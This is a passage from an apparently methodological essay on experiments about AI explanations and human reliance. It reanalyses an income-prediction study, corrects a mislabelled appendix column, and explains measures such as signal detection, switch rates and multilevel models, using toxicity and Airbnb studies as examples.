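The two big differences show very little about explanations, because AB differs from both CD and EF in the prediction as well as in the explanation. A participant who never read the explanations and always answered according to education would agree with the AI on A, B, G and H and disagree on C, D, E and F. Her answers would produce differences of 100 points in the first two rows of the table and would count as strong evidence that relevance and mechanism matter.

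Chen, Feng and colleagues point this out and warn that neither comparison can show that the explanation had an effect. The 70 participants behaved much like the woman with her hand over the screen, giving the answer that education suggests in 458 of 560 cases (82%). Some participants in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues also said they overrode a prediction because they already had a strong view of the outcome.

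Only the comparison of AB with GH isolates the effect of the explanation. Participants who ignored the explanations would agree equally often in both cells, apart from chance. Participants agreed 7.14 points less often when the AI named age, so at least some read the explanation and acted on it.

This effect is small, a difference of ten answers (127 against 117). The reported t-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percentage points. Eight of the ten answers were about young people with master's degrees, where 60 participants agreed with the prediction when the AI named education and 52 when it named age. For older people with a middle-school education, 67 and 65 participants agreed. Nearly everyone already agreed that these people earned less than $50,000, so the explanation could change few answers.

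The bottom row of the results matters more for whether people can catch errors by noticing that the model used the wrong inputs. If odd reasons make people suspicious, they should accept surprising predictions less often when the reason is also odd. If anything, the opposite happened. Participants accepted 35 of the surprising predictions when the AI named age, the odd reason, and 31 when it named education, the relevant one. None of the paper's hypotheses covers this comparison, and a difference of four answers could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that an irrelevant explanation made people more likely to reject a surprising prediction. Averaged over both rows, the relevant explanation raised agreement by only 2.14 points, while a consistent prediction raised it by 63.57.

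A possible reason is that participants had made up their minds before they got to the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* assumed that participants would look at every explanation carefully, but found that they often did not read them in detail. It raises the possibility that people look more closely when the AI contradicts their first choice. But in the income experiment, the explanation made a detectable difference only when the AI agreed with the participant's first choice.

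### Relevance or mechanism?

Even the 7.14 points can't be attributed to relevance alone, because AB and GH also differ in mechanism. Profile G uses a less important feature, but it also predicts a high income from low age, which is the wrong way round.

The design makes it impossible to separate the two. Write C = +1 for a consistent prediction and −1 for an inconsistent one, R = +1 for a relevant explanation and −1 for an irrelevant one, and M = +1 when the mechanism is as expected and −1 when it isn't. In all eight profiles,

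M = C × R.

The reason is that education and age always point to opposite predictions. If the AI names education, the mechanism is as expected exactly when the prediction follows education and is therefore consistent. If the AI names age, the mechanism is as expected exactly when the prediction follows age and is therefore inconsistent. A researcher who chooses the prediction and the named feature therefore also determines the mechanism.

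In statistics, C × R is the interaction between consistency and relevance, that is, how far the effect of one depends on the other. It can be calculated from the results in two ways:

- Effect of mechanism: average agreement in AB and CD minus average agreement in EF and GH, which is (90.71 + 25.00)/2 − (22.14 + 83.57)/2 = 5.00 points.
- Interaction: half the difference between the effect of relevance in the top row and in the bottom row, which is (7.14 − (−2.86))/2 = 5.00 points.

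These numbers are equal because they come from the same comparison. The result could mean that people care about relevance only when the prediction is what they expected. It could also mean that they care a little about relevance regardless of the prediction (2.14 points) and more about whether the named feature pushes the prediction in a sensible direction (5.00 points). The second reading gives 2.14 + 5.00 = 7.14 for the top row and 2.14 − 5.00 = −2.86 for the bottom row. Both readings fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test on these 70 people could distinguish between them.

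These possibilities call for different kinds of explanation. If people react to direction, a highlight that names a feature without showing which way it pushed the prediction omits the useful part. Some field evidence suggests that clashes of this kind affect professionals too. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors at a public employment service a real model that predicted the risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the disputed feature and away from others that mattered.

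### Taking intuition away

For the anonymised group, Chen, Feng and colleagues replaced education and age with "feature A" and "feature B", each with a value between 0 and 1. A 25-year-old with a master's degree appeared as 0.85 on feature A and 0.13 on feature B. Participants read that a neural network had combined education, age and many other factors into these two numbers. The predictions and highlights were the same as in the regular group.

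The anonymised group agreed with 70.64% of predictions and the whole regular group with 54.32% (t = 7.29, p < 0.001). Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI when they have no strong intuitions about the task.

The design largely determines the figure for the regular group. Half of its predictions contradict the assumed intuition, so a participant who always follows education agrees with exactly four of the eight. A participant who always follows age, or always answers "above $50,000", also agrees with four. Anyone who follows a fixed rule and ignores the AI will score 50%.

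This result depends on the mix of profiles. The 70 participants with the assumed beliefs agreed with 87.14% of consistent predictions and 23.57% of inconsistent ones. If six of the eight predictions had been consistent and these rates had stayed the same, they would have agreed with 0.75 × 87.14 + 0.25 × 23.57 = 71.25% of predictions, slightly more than the anonymised group. With a real model that usually makes sensible predictions, people with intuitions could easily agree more often than people without them.

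"Over-rely" is also the wrong word for what the anonymised group did, because without true incomes nobody can show that they relied on the AI too much. They may have relied on it too little, since by the logic of Theorem 2 people without intuitions should accept every prediction, and these participants rejected 29% of them.

The groups also differed in ways other than their intuitions. Only the regular group answered the questions about education and age, which may have encouraged them to use their beliefs about these factors a minute later. Only the anonymised group heard about a neural network, which may have changed how impressive the AI sounded.

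### A mislabelled column

The paper's appendix seems to contradict the 70.64%. It lists an agreement rate for each profile, and the eight rates for the anonymised group range from 39.31% to 48.70%, with an average of 45%. Every participant answered one question of each type, so the average over profiles has to equal the average over participants, but the two figures are 45% and 70.64%.

Chen, Feng and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, and the version revised for that journal has the same column. Chacha Chen, the paper's first author, keeps a GitHub repository that summarizes earlier human studies but does not include the experiment's data. Chen's website links to the paper, slides, a video and that summary, but not to any correction.

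Arithmetic resolves the discrepancy anyway. The printed figures can't be agreement rates for 106 people, because none of them is a whole number of people out of 106. They are standard deviations. If k out of n people agree, and agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the standard deviation of the answers is

√( k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)) ).

For n = 106 and k = 84, this is 0.4075, and the figure printed for profile A is 40.75%. The other seven match a whole number of people just as exactly:

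| Profile | Printed figure | People who agreed (of 106) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.75% | 84 | 79.2% |
| B | 45.26% | 76 | 71.7% |
| C | 41.41% | 83 | 78.3% |
| D | 39.31% | 86 | 81.1% |
| E | 47.25% | 71 | 67.0% |
| F | 48.70% | 66 | 62.3% |
| G | 48.45% | 67 | 63.2% |
| H | 48.70% | 66 | 62.3% |

A standard deviation can't distinguish 84 people who agree from 84 who disagree, so each row has two possible solutions. But the total settles it. The higher numbers add up to 599 agreements in 848 answers, which is 70.64%, and any other choice gives a lower total. The headline figure is therefore right, and the appendix printed the wrong statistic. (The regular group's column is fine. It gives the true agreement rates of the 70 participants with the assumed beliefs.)

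The recovered rates also show that disguising the features did not remove every intuition. Participants agreed with 77.6% of predictions on profiles A to D and 63.7% on E to H. Only in A to D does the highlighted number match the prediction, with a high number for a high income or a low number for a low one. The difference of 14 points is about four and a half standard errors if each answer counts as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. Since both sets of profiles contain the same people and the same predictions, only the highlight can explain it. Participants still seem to have assumed that a higher value of a feature means a higher income, even though they didn't know what the feature was.

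This effect of the explanation is larger than the 7.14 points in the regular group, which makes sense because these participants had little else to go on. The anonymised participants had no reason to consider feature A more important than feature B, and which of the two the AI highlighted made almost no difference overall (70.0% agreement for A, 71.2% for B). They responded to direction, which favours mechanism over relevance. The regular group's results show the same pattern, so mechanism is the better guess there too, though the groups differed in too many ways to be sure.

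### How to build a better version

The most important change is to use real people whose incomes are known, so that some predictions are right and others are wrong. Crossing right and wrong with consistency and relevance gives eight cells. With six profiles in each and 25 seconds per profile, the task would take 20 minutes. The researchers would also need to tell participants how often the AI is right. The income experiment told them that about half of the profiles had incomes above $50,000, but not how accurate the AI was, so nobody can say how often a sensible participant should have followed it. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) discusses a related problem in a study of flight delays, whose researchers concluded that explanations promoted overreliance. Participants never learned how common delays are, so even a perfectly rational one could not have worked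 out from the screen how likely a delay was.

A second group should see the same profiles and predictions without explanations. The drop in agreement from 90.71% to 83.57% could mean that naming age made people less likely to agree or that naming education made them more likely to. If people without an explanation agreed 91% of the time, the irrelevant explanation would have caused the drop. If they agreed 84% of the time, the relevant explanation would have persuaded people to accept predictions they would otherwise have questioned, which is worrying if some of those predictions are wrong. Participants should stay in one group throughout, as they did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, because someone who has seen twenty explanations may be suspicious of a profile without one. In a separate part of that study, people used the explanations to predict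 the AI's output on new images. This can show whether an explanation failed because people didn't understand it or because understanding it didn't help.

Adding features would separate relevance from mechanism. Suppose the profiles included working hours, and the AI predicts a high income for a 24-year-old with a master's degree who works 60 hours a week. The explanation could name education, long hours or youth. For a participant who thinks that education matters most and that long hours raise income, replacing education with hours changes relevance but not mechanism. Replacing hours with youth changes the mechanism, while both features remain less important than education. The experiment could also include a feature that participants consider useless, such as an ID number. The "irrelevant" explanation named age, which participants considered informative, since all 70 had just told the researchers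 that income rises with age. This was a milder test than the cases that first made people hope for explanations, such as those involving patient IDs or snow.

The experiment would also benefit from more profiles, and more varied ones. With two answers per cell, a participant's agreement rate in a cell can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Eight answers per cell would roughly halve the margin of error on the 7.14 points, provided that people don't differ much in how they respond to explanations. The current profiles cover only two kinds of person, and a wider range would show whether the effect is specific to profiles of young people with master's degrees.

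Finally, the researchers could keep more of their participants. They excluded 66 of the 136 people in the regular group from the tests of explanations because these people didn't hold the assumed beliefs. For someone who thinks both features raise income and age matters more, the same eight profiles still fill the four cells, but in a different arrangement. C and D become consistent predictions with relevant explanations, E and F consistent with irrelevant explanations, G and H inconsistent with relevant explanations, and A and B inconsistent with irrelevant explanations. Including these people in the analysis would test whether the 7.14 points depend on what a person believes or only on the word "education".

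## What agreement with the model measures, and what to measure besides

Chen, Feng and colleagues judged the income experiment by the agreement rate, because they had no true incomes to compare the answers with. But two people can have the same agreement rate even if one mostly accepts good predictions and the other accepts good and bad ones equally often.

### Splitting the agreement rate

Let p be the model's accuracy, a(right) the share of its right predictions that a person accepts, and a(wrong) the share of its wrong predictions that the person accepts. The agreement rate is

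A = p · a(right) + (1 − p) · a(wrong).

In a task with two possible answers, joint accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, is

J = p · a(right) + (1 − p) · (1 − a(wrong)).

Accepting a wrong prediction raises A and lowers J. (With more than two answers, the second formula gives only an upper limit, because a person can reject a wrong prediction and then choose another wrong answer.)

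Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 100 predictions, of which 80 are right.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 84% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 72% |

Ana and Ben each reject 16 predictions, but eight of the predictions Ana rejects are wrong, compared with only four of Ben's. With the same 84% agreement rate, joint accuracy could be anywhere from 64%, if none of the 16 were wrong, to 96%, if all of them were. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case, in which a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its predictions. Their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

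A change in the agreement rate is just as hard to interpret. Ana could improve her accuracy from 80% to 84% by accepting four more right predictions, which would raise her agreement rate from 84% to 88%, or by rejecting four more wrong ones, which would lower it to 80%. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the general point that two interventions can improve accuracy equally while changing agreement in opposite directions.

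### Suspicion and discernment

An explanation might make people better at telling wrong predictions from right ones, or it might just make them more willing to reject any prediction. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. When someone checks a model's predictions, rejecting a wrong one is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from an AI.

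The theory assumes that every prediction gives the checker some amount of doubt. The amount varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong predictions sits somewhat higher than the curve for right ones. The checker rejects a prediction when her doubt exceeds a threshold. Her discernment, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

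where z turns a percentage into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The response criterion, c, shows where she has put the threshold:

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A value of zero puts it midway between the curves, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to reject.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 10% | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 | 0.77 |
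| Ben | 20% | 15% | −0.84 + 1.04 = 0.19 | 0.94 |

Both are reluctant to reject, but Ana has some ability to spot errors and Ben has almost none.

Suppose that explanations make Ana more suspicious of the model but don't help her tell right predictions from wrong ones. Her threshold for rejecting a prediction drops until she rejects 30% of the right ones. With d′ still at 1.03, she also rejects 69% of the wrong ones. She now catches about 14 of the 20 errors instead of 8, and a researcher who looked only at overreliance would report that explanations had cut it from 60% to 31%. But she also rejects 24 right predictions instead of 8, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

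This is a practical worry. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, so at least five reported the first without the second. (Some of them may also report accuracy, which would let a reader work out the missing rate.)

More suspicion can be the right choice, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the threshold as the result of weighing the harms and benefits of each outcome. If Ana only wants to be right as often as possible, she should reject about 3% of the right predictions and 20% of the wrong ones. She would then be right 81.5% of the time, 1.5 points more than if she accepted everything. If missing an error is four times as bad as rejecting a right prediction, her best threshold is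 midway between the curves, where she rejects 30% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, almost exactly as the suspicious Ana does.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the opposite shift in real data. In this experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 people judge whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw explanations, which were short texts rather than feature-importance displays. The d′ and c in this table follow from the published rates:

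| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, because participants gained about 3.5 points by accepting more of the right advice and lost only about 0.6 by accepting more of the wrong advice. The researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on acceptance depended on whether the advice was right (p ≈ 0.4), so the small rise in d′ could easily be chance. Participants would have scored 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

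Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to 16 sets of experimental data in which people saw explanations. They had expected that explanations might raise discernment and make people readier to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either. (They count following right advice as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.)

The bell curves are an assumption, and they may poorly describe someone who rejects every prediction that relies on snow and accepts all the others. So it is best to publish the two acceptance rates along with d′, so that readers who doubt the curves can see what people did.

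### The seven points in the income experiment

In the income experiment, agreement with expected predictions was 7.14 points lower (ten answers out of 140) when the AI named age instead of education. Naming age would have raised accuracy by 7 points if all ten answers had been rejections of wrong predictions, but lowered it by 7 points if all ten had been rejections of right ones.

If the AI had been right on 80% of these predictions, naming age would raise accuracy only if its effect were more than four times as strong on wrong predictions as on right ones. The arithmetic is the same as for odd-looking explanations.

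There is no obvious reason why it would. Chen, Feng and colleagues chose the highlights without reference to any true answer, so the ten rejections would most likely fall on right and wrong predictions in proportion, with about eight on right predictions and two on wrong ones. Participants would then get 6 fewer answers right out of 140, a drop in accuracy of 4.3 percentage points. They might have done better if the highlight affected them mostly on profiles where they already had good reason to doubt the model, but nobody can check this without true incomes. The drop in agreement shows that the explanation influenced people, but it can't show whether they benefited.

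### Measuring who changes their mind

The agreement rate also includes every case in which the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. To exclude these cases, researchers ask for an answer before and after the advice and calculate the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) limits its measures of appropriate reliance to disagreements because someone who agreed from the start gives no clear sign of relying on the system.

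*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using grades, family background and information about tuition and debt. Each participant judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw feature importance as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

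When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, slightly below the AI's 73%.

Many studies report these results as two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

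- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the dropout study, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 66% of the time when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues report averages of 34% and 80% for ten data sets, including skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews, in which people had AI advice without explanations. Participants in the ten data sets switched much less often, but they were about equally good at telling when to switch. In both cases, people were 14 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

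Someone who switches at random has two rates that add up to 100%, so a high value for one alone means little. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, but this ratio also depends on how suspicious people are. The ratio for all of Ana's cases would rise from 1.5 (90% over 60%) to 2.3 (70% over 31%) when she became more suspicious, although she was no better at spotting errors.

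*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes how researchers can also use people's first answers to calculate how well they would do if they combined those answers with the AI's in the best possible way. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. Always switching to the AI's answer would have been right in 62% of disagreements (21 out of 34). People were right in about 52%, because they usually stuck with their first answer. They could have gained about ten percentage points without getting any better at recognising bad advice.

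For numerical answers, the usual counterpart of switching is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If someone guesses an income of $40,000, the AI predicts $60,000 and the person settles on $55,000, the weight is 0.75. Like the agreement rate, this formula doesn't include the correct answer. A weight of 0.75 is good if the stranger earns $56,000 and bad if she earns $42,000, so researchers should compare the weights people give to accurate and inaccurate advice. The formula fails if the first answer equals the advice, because it divides by zero.

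### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers can learn more by asking participants to rate how likely each prediction is to be wrong than by asking them to accept or reject it, because ratings distinguish mild doubt from near certainty. A researcher can then take every pair of one wrong and one right prediction and calculate how often the wrong one has the higher rating. This percentage, known as the area under the ROC curve, is 50% for someone who can't tell wrong predictions from right ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would be 77% for Ana and 55% for Ben, wherever they put their thresholds.

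Ratings can also reveal a benefit that would not show up in accept-or-reject decisions. For example, balanced SHAP weights can give the alien a reason to doubt a prediction but not to overrule it.

General questions about trust are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even with a perfect correlation, these questions would have the same problems as the agreement rate, because people can say they trust an AI without knowing when it is wrong.

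### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure for the justifications that language models give with their answers, such as the steps of a calculation. They call it error verifiability, and it could equally be used for feature-importance explanations. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. This sorts the cases into four groups:

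| | Rater misjudged it without the justification | Rater judged it correctly without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Accepted an error | Rejected an error |
| Right answer | Rejected a right answer | Accepted a right answer |

A rater then judges the answers with the justification. The score, v_bal, is the share of correct judgements in each group, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, because she gets 0% in the top row and 100% in the bottom row. A rater who ignores the justification and repeats her first judgement also scores 0.5, because she gets 0% in the left column and 100% in the right. A high agreement rate therefore can't produce a high score by itself.

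Zhu and colleagues allow the two judgements to come from different raters, but the measure has a weakness when they do. Two people might each be right 84% of the time and make their mistakes at random. If one rates the answers without justifications and the other rates them with completely useless justifications, the second person is still right 84% of the time in every group, so v_bal is 0.84. To find out what the justifications contributed, a researcher would need to have the second person also rate the answers without them and compare the two scores.

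Giving right and wrong predictions equal weight also favours suspicion when most predictions are right. If we ignore the split by first judgement, Ana's average over right and wrong predictions rises from 65% to 69% when she becomes suspicious, while her actual accuracy falls by ten points.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, and found that more accurate models didn't give answers that were easier to verify. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, training on preferences between answers made errors in grade-school maths harder to catch. When shown a justification, raters recognised 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, but this fell to 60% after the training. The researchers suspect that the training made bad justifications more convincing by making them more fluent.

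They also ran a small study with 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each student rated eight answers of each kind, so the difference is four answers out of 152, far too few to show that justifications did harm.

### Which groups to compare

All of these measures need a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what a difference in results means. Ideally, an experiment randomly assigns people to four groups. One works without AI, one sees only the prediction, one sees the prediction with its explanation, and one sees the prediction with a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about how the model reached the prediction.

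| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction only − no AI | The effect of the prediction |
| Explanation − prediction only | The full effect of adding the explanation |
| Explanation − placebo | The effect of what the explanation says |
| Placebo − prediction only | The effect of having any explanation on the screen |
| Explanation − no AI | The prediction and explanation together |

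A designer needs the second row to decide whether to add explanations. When it is calculated with payoffs instead of accuracy, it gives the behavioural value of an explanation. But it can be positive for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. A highlight might make people look at the screen for longer, or make the AI seem more competent. In the hotel-review experiment, heatmaps of random words produced most of the gain that real heatmaps did.

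Random highlights are an imperfect placebo because people may notice that they are nonsense and become suspicious. An alternative is to show a real explanation from another case with the same prediction, if the inputs are similar enough. No model produced the highlights in the income experiment, so by this standard they were all placebos.

To measure discernment, a researcher has to compare the groups separately on right and wrong predictions. In the used-car study, participants without explanations accepted right advice 9.9 percentage points more often than wrong advice (69.9% against 60.0%). With explanations, the gap was 12.3 points. The effect on discernment is the difference between those gaps, 2.4 points. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped people.

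The groups also have to see the same AI. In the dropout study, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 among people without AI experience. (The paper calls this "6.5x as likely", but with its baseline odds of 0.574, the chance of switching went from 36% to 79%, which is about twice as likely.) The paper attributes the difference to the format of the explanation, but some of it could come from a change of AI between rounds. The groups with no explanation and with highlights saw scripted predictions in the first round, while the text and bar-chart groups saw a real model's predictions in the second.

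These participants switched more often, but they were no better at telling whether the AI was right. Those who saw texts and had no AI experience switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of only 0.11.

### Repeated answers from the same person

The used-car study collected 3,840 answers from 240 people, who each judged 16 cars. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. An analysis that treats the answers as independent will usually overstate the precision of comparisons between groups.

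Suppose 100 people give 20 answers each, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2. The variance of a group average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with independent answers. The 2,000 answers are therefore about as informative as 417 independent ones, and the margin of error is more than twice as wide as it would be if all 2,000 were independent.

Answers to the same case also resemble each other, since some errors are easy for everyone to spot. A multilevel model handles both problems by giving each person and each case an adjustment of its own. For an experiment on error detection, it could look like this:

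P(reject) = Φ(β₀ + β₁·W + β₂·E + β₃·W·E + u + v).

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a point on the bell curve back into a probability. W is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is 1 if the person sees an explanation. u is the person's tendency to reject predictions, and v is the case's tendency to be rejected. β₁ is d′ without an explanation, and β₃ is how much the explanation changes d′. β₂ is how much the explanation changes people's readiness to reject right predictions. In the story about Ana, β₂ is 0.76 and β₃ is zero, so the explanation made her more likely to reject predictions but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

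The multilevel model also avoids a problem with calculating d′ separately for each person. Someone who sees four wrong predictions and accepts them all has a hit rate of zero, for which z is minus infinity. The multilevel model estimates the average from everyone's answers together, so one such participant doesn't make the estimate infinite.

In the used-car study, the adjustments for people were practically zero, while those for cars were large, with a standard deviation of 0.929 on the log-odds scale. For a car one standard deviation harder than average, a 65% chance of a correct decision would fall to 42%. Only 16 of the 64 cars came with wrong advice, so all the study's findings about error detection depend on those 16.

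The dropout study is weaker in this respect. Its main model of switching adjusts for people and cases, but the test comparing the 48% with the 34% treats all answers as independent. Each participant also saw only four wrong suggestions. If one of those four students had an unusually misleading record, it could distort the result, and recruiting more participants would not correct that.

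## Testing real models whose errors are known

With a trained model and cases whose true answers are known, researchers can count how many errors people catch, but they lose control over the explanations. In the income experiment, Chen, Feng and colleagues could show the same 24-year-old with the same prediction and change only the highlighted feature. A real model and a given explanation method produce one explanation per case, so to see how people react to an age highlight, a researcher has to find a different person whose prediction depended on age. That person will also have a different job or different working hours, and the model may be wrong more often about people like that. If participants accept fewer of these predictions, the cause could be those other differences rather than the highlight.

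Researchers therefore usually randomise whether people see an explanation, or which kind they see. This tests the display as a whole, with whatever mix of relevant and irrelevant explanations the model produces.

### Why researchers add extra errors

A good model makes few errors. The income model of Chen, Liao and colleagues would get about three of 16 typical cases wrong. The researchers gave each participant ten right predictions and six wrong ones instead. They chose not to train a worse model because they thought its errors and explanations would be unrealistic for a system anyone would use.

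When a model is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) wanted a sample in which such persuasion wouldn't help. Their model sorted comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages into four levels of toxicity, and it correctly classified 86% of ordinary comments. For the experiment they picked 96 comments, half of which the model had misclassified according to the existing labels. They then had 108 people label the comments again, and by the new labels the model was right only 37.5% of the time.

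Including extra model errors in an experiment creates two problems. Participants may become more suspicious of the model than they would be in normal use, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge. Their overall accuracy is also measured on an unrealistic mix of right and wrong predictions. Researchers can correct for the mix by measuring accuracy separately on right and wrong predictions and weighting the two results by the natural shares of those predictions, but this doesn't correct for the effects of added suspicion.

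### Highlighting the words that made a comment toxic

Participants in the toxicity experiment predicted what share of 54 other people had called a comment toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. This task falls between emulation and discovery, because the right answer depends on human judgement, but on strangers' judgement rather than the participant's own. Carton and colleagues recruited 480 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 80 to each of six groups. Each worker judged 48 comments and earned $1.25 plus five cents for each right answer. Those who saw the model's predictions also read that the model was "not entirely reliable".

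The model consisted of two neural networks. One selected words from the comment and the other made the prediction from those words alone, so the highlights showed exactly which words the prediction was based on. LIME and SHAP can't guarantee this, because they calculate each word's influence afterwards. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it tended to highlight nothing. One group saw "partial" highlights, which marked only the most toxic passage. Another saw "keyword" highlights, which marked words that a much simpler model rated as toxic in any context.

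| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Guessed too low | Guessed too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction, full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
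| Prediction, partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction, keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Showing the prediction raised agreement by ten points but did not raise accuracy. Adding the full highlights changed accuracy by 0.1 points and agreement by 0.2. Carton and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, which implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The highlights are therefore unlikely to have improved accuracy much, though they may have helped a little.

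The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Among participants who saw no prediction, those with highlights more often guessed too low a level of toxicity (35.3% of answers against 27.6%) and less often too high a level (13.3% against 17.9%), but they were no more accurate overall. Carton and colleagues suspect that these participants concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. Participants who saw both predictions and highlights were also somewhat more willing to question a "toxic" prediction and less willing to question a "harmless" one, which usually came without highlights they could dispute.

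The clearest benefit was speed. Highlights saved people who saw predictions about two seconds per comment.

The highlights had no effect on accuracy, perhaps because most readers can find the rude words in a comment by themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes harmless comments that a classifier had called toxic, where SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. To catch such an error, the reader has to judge the context, and the highlight doesn't help with that. Written explanations may help more. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with more than 450 participants, free-text explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts.

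### Comparing real explanations with fake ones

The keyword highlights came from a different model, so they didn't show the reasons for the prediction, yet the results were almost the same as with real highlights. Two other experiments deliberately included a fake explanation.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had 796 people compare pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate on new listings. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw bar charts of feature weights, which came from ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of simple linear model), from SHAP, or from a random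 number generator.

| Weights shown | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random weights were right 60.2% of the time, perhaps because the screen also showed how far off each model had been on one listing. Someone who ignored the weights and always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which is almost exactly what this group scored. Without the random-weights group for comparison, a researcher could easily have credited an explanation for that 60%.

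SHAP beat the random weights by nine points with 27 features, but the SHAP group may have had an easier choice. The accuracy scores of its two models differed by 0.36, compared with 0.14 for ridge and 0.15 for lasso. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other. As in the husky experiment, participants judged whole models rather than looking for individual errors.

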